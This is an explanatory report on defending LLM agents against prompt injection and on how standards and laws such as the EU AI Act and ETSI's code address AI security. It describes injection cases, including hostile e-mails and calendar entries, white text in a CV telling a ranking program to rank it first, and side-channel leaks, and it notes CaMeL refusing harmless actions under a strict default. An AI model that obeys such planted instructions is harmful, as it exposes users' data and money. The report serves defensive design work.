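The strictest pattern is the action selector. The model reads a request and picks an item from a fixed menu, such as sending the customer a link to their last order. It never receives the result, so nothing in the result can influence it. An attacker can at most make it pick the wrong item. The drawback is that the model does little more than match plain-English requests to menu items, and any request the designers didn't foresee fails.

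In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists all its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If an employee asks an office assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then e-mail the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step to this plan, but it can change what the e-mail says. A plan made of harmless-looking steps can also be risky. If the plan is to find files and move them, an attacker might trick the assistant into moving confidential files to a public drive. The pattern also gives no protection if the attacker writes the original request.

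In map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each file, so a malicious file can't affect the results for the others. To collect this month's invoices from a folder, for example, the system gives each file to a copy that has no tools and may answer only yes or no, then e-mails the files marked "yes" to the accounts department. An attacker can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could achieve as much by putting a real invoice in the folder.

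Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. If a task requires an address from an e-mail, the quarantined model finds it, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model can then instruct the software to send a report to VAR1 without receiving the address. Hostile text in the e-mail therefore never reaches the privileged model, although the address may still be the attacker's.

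Code-then-execute replaces the plan with a complete computer program, which can call tools and pass untrusted text to other models.

Context minimisation guards against hostile users. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slip in an instruction to give a large discount. The system turns the message into a database query for current offers, then deletes the message, so the instruction is gone when the model writes its answer.

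Every pattern removes some of the system's capabilities. For example, an assistant that answers questions from a company database is safer if the model never sees the query results, but then it can't check whether the results answer the question and try another query if they don't.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is the best-known version of code-then-execute. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send a confidential report to a client whose address is in some shared meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

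1. The privileged model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the notes, extracts the address, fetches the report and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it reaches the notes, it has the quarantined model extract the address in a fixed format.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may have access to it. A value derived from untrusted data counts as untrusted too.
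4. Before a tool runs, a policy written in ordinary code inspects the labels on everything the tool is about to receive, and allows or blocks the action.

Now suppose someone has edited the notes to include their own address. A fixed plan wouldn't help, because the plan was to send the report to whatever address the notes contained. In CaMeL, the address carries a label showing that it came from the notes, so the policy for sending e-mail can block the message even if neither model notices the trick.

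Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the agent test covered earlier. They attribute many of the failures to a strict default, under which CaMeL refuses any action that involves untrusted data, even if the action is harmless. A later version of the CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, reports 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the protection. The protected agent therefore completes about one-twelfth fewer tasks, which seems acceptable for an agent that handles money.

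Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL's use of two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. They thought a job that involved reading ten e-mails could take more than ten seconds with the models of the time, which is too slow for a live chat. Somebody also has to write a policy for each tool, and a company with hundreds of tools can easily end up with rules that duplicate or contradict each other.

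CaMeL treats the user's first message as trusted, so a hostile prompt that an employee pastes in from a website can defeat it. It also doesn't check the text that the user reads. If a PDF contains a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address, the assistant may repeat that line in its summary, and the user may obey it.

Programs can also leak secrets indirectly. Suppose a secret is a number and a program fetches a web page that many times. Whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the visits, even though the program never sent it. Error messages and running time can leak secrets in similar ways.

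Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. Read-only actions on open data would need a basic check, changes to the user's own files might need a quick confirmation, and e-mails and payments would need the full checks and a strong form of approval. This is sensible and would probably recover some of the lost tasks. But Tallam and Miller work for a security company and offer only brief internal tests of parts of their design.

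### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a much simpler tool, closer to a rule of thumb. It lists three properties an agent can have:

- (A) It processes untrustworthy input.
- (B) It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- (C) It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in a single session. If it needs all three, a person must approve its actions, or they must be verified by some other reliable check.

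Meta illustrates this with an e-mail assistant that receives spam instructing it to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so the developer can stop it by removing any one. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or write only to trusted recipients unless the user has approved the draft. An agent can also switch which properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

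The refund assistant breaks the rule because it reads strangers' e-mails, looks things up in the order database and pays out money. A developer can work that out in five minutes, which is the rule's great advantage over CaMeL. But the rule treats each property as simply present or absent, so a function that refunds up to 50 euros to the original card counts as C just like one that can send any sum anywhere, though the second is far more dangerous. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes.

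Meta intends the rule to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meanwhile, it is researching whether other AI agents could take over some approvals from people. That would be convenient for agents that run in the background, but the check on one model would then depend partly on another model that can also be confused.

Newer products confine the agent instead of counting its properties. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, named after Willison's term for a similar set of three properties, describes how OpenClaw can run its tools in a separate container (a partly sealed-off environment on a computer) for each session. Users have to switch this on, and according to OpenClaw's documentation, it isn't a perfect barrier. Another product, nono, uses the core of the operating system to block access to sensitive files from the moment an agent starts, and the model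 can't override the block.

Such barriers limit the damage an agent can do outside them, but they don't stop it from misusing what it is allowed to use. Tallam and Miller note that if a confined agent can send e-mail, an attacker can still get it to e-mail a secret.

### Giving agents their own identity

A check outside the model has to establish which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. That is often impossible because people give agents their own passwords. NIST's *Back to the Future* calls this a common but bad practice, since nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent took an action.

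Developers take a similar shortcut when they give agents long-lived API keys, strings of characters that grant access to anyone who has them. These keys are often left unprotected in settings files and logs, and a thief who finds one can generally use it until someone cancels it.

Developers can instead give each agent its own identity and a credential made for the task. A token for the refund assistant could be valid for five minutes, and only for a refund of at most 40 euros on one order. If someone stole it an hour later, it would have expired. Developers can build much of this with existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets people give one service limited access to another. An addition called DPoP ties a token to a secret key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

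In October 2026 NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), drawing on more than 600 responses to its February concept paper. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should intervene when the stakes are higher. The tenets also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and call for its actions to be recorded in a log it can't alter.

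NIST says that stopping a confused deputy requires combining several of these ideas. Delegation means that the agent acts with rights someone has given it, and least privilege keeps those rights to a minimum. The policy is separate from the agent, and access decisions are deterministic, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, which a language model can't guarantee. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, adds that excessive privileges can do more damage when an agent has them than when a person does, because agents work faster and on a larger scale.

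NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, says that agents expect more detailed answers from identity systems than those systems, which are still maturing, can provide. Consumers' own agents are the hardest case, because a shop may be unable to tell a customer from an agent logged in with the customer's password.

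Good credentials also solve only part of the problem. If a hostile e-mail manipulates an assistant that properly holds a refund token, the payment system will still receive a valid token. The amount and the recipient therefore have to come from a source the e-mail can't influence.

Human approval works less well when an agent constantly asks for permission, because people who see too many requests stop reading them. NIST compares these constant requests to a known attack in which criminals flood someone with login notifications until the person taps "approve". Some model providers are working on "flight plans", which a person approves once instead of at every step. A flight plan resembles plan-then-execute and has the same weakness if hostile text can change its details later.

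### Rebuilding the refund assistant

The shop's original assistant reads an e-mail, looks up the order and pays the refund, all within one conversation. A safer version separates these jobs. Because the task is the same every time, a programmer can write the steps once, and the shop doesn't need CaMeL. CaMeL and plan-then-execute would also be risky here, because both trust the user's request and the user may be trying to steal from the shop.

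The new version could work as follows, with limits that suit a small shop:

1. **Identify the customer.** Ordinary software sends a login link to the e-mail address on the order. After that, the system can open only this customer's orders.
2. **Read the complaint.** A model without tools receives the e-mail and the photo, and fills in a form with three fields: which of the customer's purchases is affected, which of eight listed faults it has, and whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. It can also choose "unclear", but it can't write free text. Software rejects a form that contains anything else.
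3. **Look up the facts.** Software takes the price, the date and the payment card from the order database. No figure from the e-mail enters the calculation.
4. **Apply a fixed rule.** Software approves a refund if the item cost no more than 50 euros, the customer bought it within the last 60 days, nobody has refunded it already, and the customer has had no other automatic refund in six months. Automatic refunds stop for the day when the shop's total reaches 500 euros.
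5. **Ask a person about the rest.** An employee handles everything that fails the rule, and every complaint that involves an injury or an electrical fault. The employee sees the original e-mail beside the order record instead of the model's summary, because a manipulated model could write a persuasive one.
6. **Pay.** Only the refund service holds a credential for the payment system. Its refund function has no field for an account number, so the money can go only to the card used for the purchase.
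7. **Reply.** Another model writes the answer from the form and the decision. It never sees the customer's e-mail, and software removes any links from its reply.

The software also logs every form and every refusal. David C recommends watching for failed attempts, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Ten rejected forms from one customer in an afternoon would be a good reason to investigate.

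The kettle e-mail can now do very little. The reading model still receives its hidden instruction and may still follow it, but the form has no field for the attacker's account. At most, the instruction can make the model report a crack in an intact kettle. The attacker then keeps the kettle and gets 40 euros back on the card that paid for it, but could have got the same result by writing one false sentence about a crack.

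### The lie that still works

An attacker can still lie to the system. For example, a customer writes that a kettle arrived with a crack near the handle and attaches a doctored photo. Separating instructions from data, however well the system does it, does not prevent this attack because the e-mail contains no instruction. The shop pays the false claim even though every component works as designed.

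Shops had this problem long before AI, and a human clerk might well believe the same story. But the fraud now takes less effort, because a language model can write twenty different complaints in a minute. The limits still help. A thief with twenty customer accounts and twenty real purchases at 50 euros each could claim 1,000 euros, but the daily limit would spread that over at least two days. The shop could also ask a random sample of customers to send the item back, though that costs postage and annoys honest people.

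Attackers could also exploit the limits. They could use up the 500 euros every morning, so that honest customers have to wait for an employee. Or they could send hundreds of unclear complaints, hoping that a tired employee starts to approve refunds without reading the complaints. The shop would need to limit how many open complaints one customer can have.

The new assistant is also less useful than the old one. The old one could handle an e-mail about a broken kettle, a late toaster and a change of address, but the new one has to pass it to a person. It can't offer a spare lid if the form has no field for one, or pay a customer whose card has expired. Its replies will be blander, because the model that writes them isn't given the detail that the kettle was a wedding present. If 300 of every 1,000 complaints now take an employee five minutes each, that is 25 hours of work.

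This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for the shop, because most refund requests are alike and a form can cover them. It is much worse for a programming agent, which has to read strangers' code, change files and run the result in an order nobody can predict. The agent's developer can't reduce the job to eight faults and a refund limit, and has to choose between a less capable agent, more supervision and more risk.

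## How voluntary standards become obligations, and whether they are followed

ETSI's baseline standard is voluntary, so a company can't be fined just for ignoring it. The standard becomes binding only if a law refers to it, a customer writes it into a contract, or a company publicly promises to follow it and a regulator enforces that promise.

Britain has turned part of one voluntary security code into law. In 2018 the government published 13 guidelines for internet-connected consumer devices such as baby monitors. ETSI turned them into a specification and then, in 2020, into a European Standard, EN 303 645. Since April 2024 a British law has required manufacturers to follow rules based on three of the 13 guidelines. They may not ship devices with a universal default password, and they must publish a contact for reporting flaws and say how long they will provide security updates.

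The British AI code has followed the same path as far as becoming the basis for a European Standard. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the government will update the code to match ETSI's text. For devices, though, Parliament chose rules that are easy to check. An inspector can find a default password in a minute, whereas testing whether a language model "withstands" attacks takes skilled people many hours, and they may still disagree about the result.

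Contracts can make a standard binding sooner than laws can. The AI Standards Hub suggests that organisations cite ETSI's standard in their procurement and supplier requirements. A hospital group that buys thousands of licences can insist on this, but a small shop will probably have to accept the developer's usual terms.

### What Article 15 demands

The EU's AI Act legally requires robustness and cybersecurity only for "high-risk" systems, and a refund assistant almost certainly isn't one. The transparency rules that took effect in August 2026 require that customers who deal directly with the assistant know it is AI.

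Suppose the same shop buys a program that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so this program has to comply. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the program and sells it under its own name.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which the system has to maintain for as long as it is in use. It treats the three differently:

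- **Accuracy.** The provider has to state the level of accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use.
- **Robustness.** The system has to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having a backup. If it keeps learning after its release, the provider has to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.
- **Cybersecurity.** The system has to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit its weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion attacks, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

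The provider doesn't have to publish a figure for robustness or cybersecurity. A shop comparing two programs that rank applicants can therefore see how accurate each one is with honest applicants, but not how easily a dishonest applicant could fool it.

Prompt injection isn't on the list of attacks. For example, an applicant might add white text to a CV telling the program to rank it first. The Act probably covers this, because the text is an input designed to make the model fail. It's less clear that the applicant is an "unauthorised third party", because the shop invited CVs. The sensible reading is that the shop authorised applicants to apply for a job, not to instruct its software, but this isn't explicit in the Act.

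### Two vague words

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15's robustness and cybersecurity requirements. One difficulty is that machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and deliberate attacks, while Article 15 discusses accidents under robustness and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. By contrast, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads the article's robustness duty as covering users and outsiders who deliberately try to get past a system's safeguards.

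The distinction matters because robustness and cybersecurity will have separate standards. If the ranking program fails on white text, one engineer may classify the failure as a robustness problem and another as a cybersecurity problem. A provider that reads only one of the standards could miss a test it needs.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) objects that the article sets goals without parameters, metrics or thresholds. It argues that a robustness requirement is meaningless unless it specifies which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes it has to survive. For a filter that picks safe videos for children, blocking a harmless video is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch shoplifters may prefer false alarms to missed thefts. A test that gives both kinds of error equal weight would not suit either use.

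For the ranking program, the shop might want the order of applicants to stay the same when someone changes the font, makes a typo or adds white text. The first two happen by accident and the third is an attack. A program could pass a thorough test with typos and still follow the instructions in the white text.

Existing standards don't help much here. The technical report on neural networks that Europe has adopted from ISO and IEC defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards for principles and vocabulary, more specific standards for each field, and a shared collection of tests that providers can extend as they learn. This would suit recruitment much better than a single text for all AI. But someone independent would have to review the collection, because providers have a reason to contribute tests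 that their own products pass.

In the meantime, companies have to answer the question themselves. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist for this kind of program. The checklist has questions about which measurements the provider used to judge cybersecurity and which thresholds show an appropriate level. These are the right questions, but a small provider would be using the checklist to find the answers.

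As with ETSI's "withstand", there is a good case for not setting a single figure, because the AI Act covers uses as different as exam grading and medical devices. Lawmakers left the details to harmonised standards, which experts can revise more easily than a law. This works only if the standards are ready on time and specific enough to use.

### What a harmonised standard is worth

When a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system complies, but they can still challenge this.

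ETSI's baseline standard doesn't give this protection, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue accordingly lists "None" for it under "directives or regulations". A provider can still use the standard as evidence of careful work, but can't rely on it to settle the legal question.

The draft standard prEN 18282, which DIN published, was written for the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15, and an annex links its clauses to the Act. It has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. It also fills a gap in the Act by defining direct and indirect prompt injection and including a clause on threats to generative models.

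It also has clauses on acceptance criteria and on what testers should assume about an attacker's knowledge, which bring it closer to a usable test than ETSI's "withstand" requirement. But where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use another if it justifies the choice in its documentation. The drafters accept that nobody can eliminate all the risks, and they don't guarantee protection against every attack. Two providers could therefore both comply while offering quite different levels of protection.

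The benefit of following a harmonised standard depends on the product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) explains who checks what. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues wrote it in their own name, but they work for Germany's accreditation body, which assesses the companies that do such checks.

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, law enforcement and most other listed uses | The provider itself |
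| Biometric systems, with harmonised standards or the EU's own "common specifications" fully applied | The provider itself or an outside body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | An outside body, with some exceptions for public authorities |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The company that sells the ranking program therefore inspects its own work, with or without a harmonised standard. A maker of facial recognition systems has a much stronger incentive to follow one, because it can then avoid an outside inspection. As a result, biometric systems will get fewer independent checks once the standards are ready, before anyone knows how well the standards work.

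### Sixteen more months

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities as the reasons.

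Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and the EU has only gained time. People who think the Act requires too little can make the same complaint about the delay, because "appropriate level" will be no clearer in December 2027 than it was in August 2026 unless the standards explain it.

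Still, enforcing a vague duty before anyone had published a way to meet it would have been worse, particularly for small companies without lawyers. If the cybersecurity standard is cited in spring 2027, providers will have about eight months to apply it, which is feasible for a company that has followed the drafts but tight for one that has to redesign a product.

The delay also enlarges an exemption. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid large changes afterwards, even though some of those changes, such as moving the ranking decision out of reach of the text in the CV, might improve security. Most AI products change so often that few will stay exempt for long.

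Once the duties apply, companies that break them can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to a summary for companies in Romania (Mondaq, 2026). Smaller companies face lower limits.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network, whatever its risk level, including products that the AI Act does not regulate. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have to ship products with secure default settings, keep a list of software components and provide security updates. Since September 2026 they have also had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

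Whether the law covers the refund assistant depends on how the shop gets it. Software that the shop installs on its own computers counts as a product, but a service it uses only through a web browser usually doesn't, although the law does cover remote services that a product needs to work. Two shops using the same model could therefore have different legal protection.

Under the law, manufacturers should not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is a known weakness of every language model, and attackers exploit it. Read strictly, the rule would keep every product that contains a language model off the market, which lawmakers can't have intended. The rule makes more sense when applied to the product as a whole. A refund assistant that can pay money into any account has an exploitable vulnerability, but one that uses the same model and can only refund the original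 card arguably doesn't.

If a high-risk AI product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, authorities also treat it as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers that part. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 regulation copied it into the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* dates the new provision to 2 August 2026, more than a year before the main duties under either law.

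Manufacturers will save work by making one declaration instead of two. But a company could check its passwords and updates carefully, write one line about data poisoning, and claim to have covered both laws. The shortcut doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, so the provider still has to meet the AI Act's requirements for those.

### American contracts and promises

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 15. The passage on secure-by-design AI in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says the government has to protect the systems it relies on from malicious inputs. It recommends that the Defense Department keep refining its guidance on AI and that the intelligence agencies publish a standard on AI assurance. Neither recommendation binds private companies that sell to the public.

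Companies that sell to the military face more pressure. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft, draw on existing NIST publications and be written into procurement rules. Congress asked for a progress report by June 2026. Once a contract includes the framework, a supplier that ignores it can lose the sale.

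The department has tried this before with ordinary cybersecurity. Contractors that handled sensitive information had until the end of 2017 to meet a NIST standard, but they mostly assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that the contractors it examined had not consistently implemented the required controls. The department then created a certification scheme, CMMC, in which outside assessors check companies with more sensitive work. The scheme began appearing in contracts in November 2025, almost eight years after the original deadline.

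Consumer protection law applies to what companies say about their products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a special law on AI. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. The company advertised 98 percent accuracy, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53 percent on general text. The resulting order bars the company from making such claims without evidence.

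An AI supplier takes a similar risk if it promises to "stop" prompt injection, or says it follows ETSI's standard when it doesn't. But this kind of enforcement mostly comes after the sale, and it can lead companies to promise less instead of improving their security. A supplier that says nothing about robustness is harder to accuse of deception, although the FTC can still call very poor security unfair.

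### The British bill

The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. The bill updates 2018 rules for services such as energy, water and transport, and extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate suppliers as critical. In October 2026 the government announced plans to amend the bill.

As introduced, the bill regulates organisations by the service they provide, not the technology they use. A water company that uses an AI agent would have to manage the risks from the agent along with its other risks. The bill would apply to the agent's developer only if the developer also ran a covered service or a regulator designated it. It would not apply to a small online shop. This is a reasonable way to protect the water supply, but it leaves the AI code voluntary for most of the companies the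 code addresses.

### How anyone checks

A requirement has little force if nobody can tell whether a company meets it. To address this for the baseline standard, ETSI has a companion document on conformity assessment, TS 104 216. techUK described the document as still in development when the standard came out, and one version is dated January 2026.

Under the companion specification to ETSI's earlier standard for consumer devices, testers check the maker's written description against the requirement, then check whether the device matches the description. This works well for default passwords and would work for many of the AI provisions, such as publishing hashes or keeping an inventory. For the provision on withstanding attacks, a tester could confirm that the company had chosen some attacks and tested its system against them, but would still need to judge whether it chose well.

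AI products create another problem, because they change after the inspection. A certificate from March may describe a model that the developer replaced in April. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known as TS 104 008, sets out a method for checking them all the time:

1. The company collects the laws, standards and internal rules that apply to the system.
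2. It breaks them down into qualities such as accuracy, robustness and privacy, and writes down the risks to each.
3. For each risk, it sets a requirement that software can measure, with a threshold, a reason for the threshold and a schedule.
4. Software collects the evidence, such as logs, model weights and test results, and compares it with the thresholds.
5. If the results are good enough, the system gets or keeps its conformity status. If they aren't, the company or its auditor adjusts the status or revokes it.

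The checks run on the schedule the company sets for each requirement, and again whenever it deploys a new model. A company can do all this itself, bring in an outside auditor or seek certification. It can also connect its checks to a supplier's, so that its system would detect when the supplier's model was no longer compliant.

In one worked example, which resembles the refund assistant, an AI system reads support tickets, summarises them and drafts replies. The company wants to keep names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers out of the system's summaries and logs, so software scans for them every week and after each deployment. The system passes if no more than 0.5 percent of entries contain personal data, and it scores 0.3 percent. The company keeps the evidence for 180 days. A second example is a program that forecasts demand for a retailer. There the check runs every day because shoppers'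 habits can change quickly.

This is an improvement on an annual visit, but much depends on step three. A system that produces 2,000 entries a week could leak personal data in ten of them every week and remain compliant. In the example, a limit of zero is impractical because the scanner raises false alarms. That is a sensible reason for a higher limit, but another company could write down a worse one.

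The method is better at detecting leaks and changing habits than attacks. Leaks show up in the logs whether or not anyone is trying to cause them. Rerunning the same hostile e-mails every Monday would miss new tricks, so the shop would have to keep adding attacks. Only a new model triggers a check automatically, so the shop should also schedule one whenever someone adds a tool or changes the system prompt.

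ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that change often. The specification is voluntary for now. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't require continuous auditing, but expects future harmonised standards to require it.

### What companies say they do

Surveys suggest that organisations have become much more aware of AI security since 2020. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, published that year by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, reported interviews with 28 organisations. Twenty-five did not know how to secure their machine learning systems and wanted guidance. The sample was small, but it included large companies and governments that took ordinary security seriously.

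In a 2024 survey for the UK government of 350 businesses that used AI or planned to, 47 percent had no security practices specifically for AI, and another 13 percent weren't sure. The World Economic Forum surveys executives and security chiefs every year. In its 2025 report, 37 percent of 321 respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them. In January 2026, 64 percent of 804 respondents said so.

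These figures don't form a single trend, because the researchers asked different people different questions, and the Forum's respondents are more likely than a typical shop owner to have a security department. A yes also doesn't show that a company's process is good, since the company could truthfully give that answer if someone fills in a form before each purchase.

In IBM's 2025 study of 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach, 13 percent reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 97 percent of those said they had lacked proper access controls for AI. This doesn't prove that the missing controls caused the breaches, since many organisations without a breach may lack them too. But limiting access is among the most basic duties in AI security standards and guidance, so the figure is a poor sign for compliance with the harder ones.

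None of these surveys measured how many companies follow ETSI's standard, NIST's profile or any other particular text. Awareness rose as more guidance came out, but news of attacks also increased, and the surveys can't show how much either contributed.

### CISA's pledge

CISA's secure-by-design pledge is a more direct test of whether companies keep voluntary promises. In May 2024, 68 software companies agreed to show measurable progress towards seven goals within a year. The goals include increasing the use of multi-factor authentication, reducing default passwords and cutting down whole classes of flaws. More than 200 companies eventually signed. The goals concern business software in general, not AI, but several signatories also sell AI.

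The pledge led many companies to publish reports on their progress, and made it easier for buyers to ask hard questions. It had no auditor and no penalty. Each company chose how to measure its progress, so buyers can't compare one report with another. The two officials most closely associated with the programme, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in April 2025.

Ivanti, which makes software for remote access, was among the first to sign the pledge. In January 2025 it disclosed that attackers were exploiting a buffer overflow in one of its products, an old type of flaw that CISA had been urging software makers to eliminate. The case shows why buyers shouldn't assume that a signer's products already meet the pledge's goals. It doesn't show that the pledge failed, since Ivanti had signed only months before and rewriting old code takes years.

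A useful evaluation would compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, before and after May 2024. Even this comparison would be hard to interpret, because companies that already planned to improve were probably the most willing to sign.

### Does following a standard help?

The best evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity. Cyber Essentials, a British scheme from 2014, certifies organisations that have five basic protections: firewalls, safe settings, prompt updates, limited access and defences against malicious software. Some government contracts require certification. In a 2015 study, researchers at Lancaster University tested the five protections against 200 common vulnerabilities on small firms' networks and found that the protections fully or partly dealt with nearly all the vulnerabilities.

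The government often cites a more striking figure, that organisations with the protections make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. That figure does not isolate the certificate's effect, because organisations that volunteer for certification probably have careful managers, up-to-date computers and money for IT, and might have made fewer claims anyway. To measure the effect of the scheme, researchers would need to compare organisations that were alike in everything except the certificate.

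The wealth manager St. James's Place required about 2,800 partner businesses to meet the stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported about 80 percent fewer security incidents afterwards. This case is more informative because every business had to take part, so careful firms couldn't select themselves. However, there was no comparison group, and other things may have changed in the same period. The true effect is probably smaller than either headline figure, though the Lancaster tests give good reason to think it's real.

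How much of this applies to AI depends on the requirement. Cyber Essentials requires measures that work, such as installing a patch that closes a known hole. The AI standards include some measures of this kind, such as narrow permissions and safe file formats, which should bring similar benefits. But they also call for robustness against attacks that nobody can fully prevent, and studies of firewalls cannot show what that requirement achieves.

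Few organisations adopt a voluntary scheme, even a good one. A decade after Cyber Essentials launched, about 3 percent of British businesses said in the government's annual survey that they followed it. A small business that hasn't adopted the scheme's five basic controls is unlikely to read 72 provisions on AI.

### The paperwork objection

Critics of compulsory standards argue that companies will produce documents instead of security. They can point to the draft cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, which calls for instructions for use and records of the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, protective measures and tests. A provider with two security engineers could easily need one of them just to write these documents, and a clever consultant could complete them all for a ranking program that can still be manipulated with hidden white text. Large companies can absorb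 the cost, so the rules may also protect them from smaller rivals.

The objection is partly right. The American defence contractors had a detailed standard and a contractual duty to follow it, but many still lacked the controls it required because for years hardly anyone checked.

But some of the paperwork is useful. If the ranking program's provider must record which attacks it tried and how many succeeded, an engineer has to run them first. The shop can ask for the report, and after an attack a regulator can compare it with what happened. A provider that invents results takes a much greater legal risk than one that never had to report any. Security staff also find it easier to get money for a test when the company can't legally sell the product without it.

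The cost is easiest to justify for documents that somebody can check against the product, such as a test report, a component list or a record of permissions. Regulators could stop requiring a ten-page statement of the company's commitment to security, which can't be checked this way, without making the shop any less safe.
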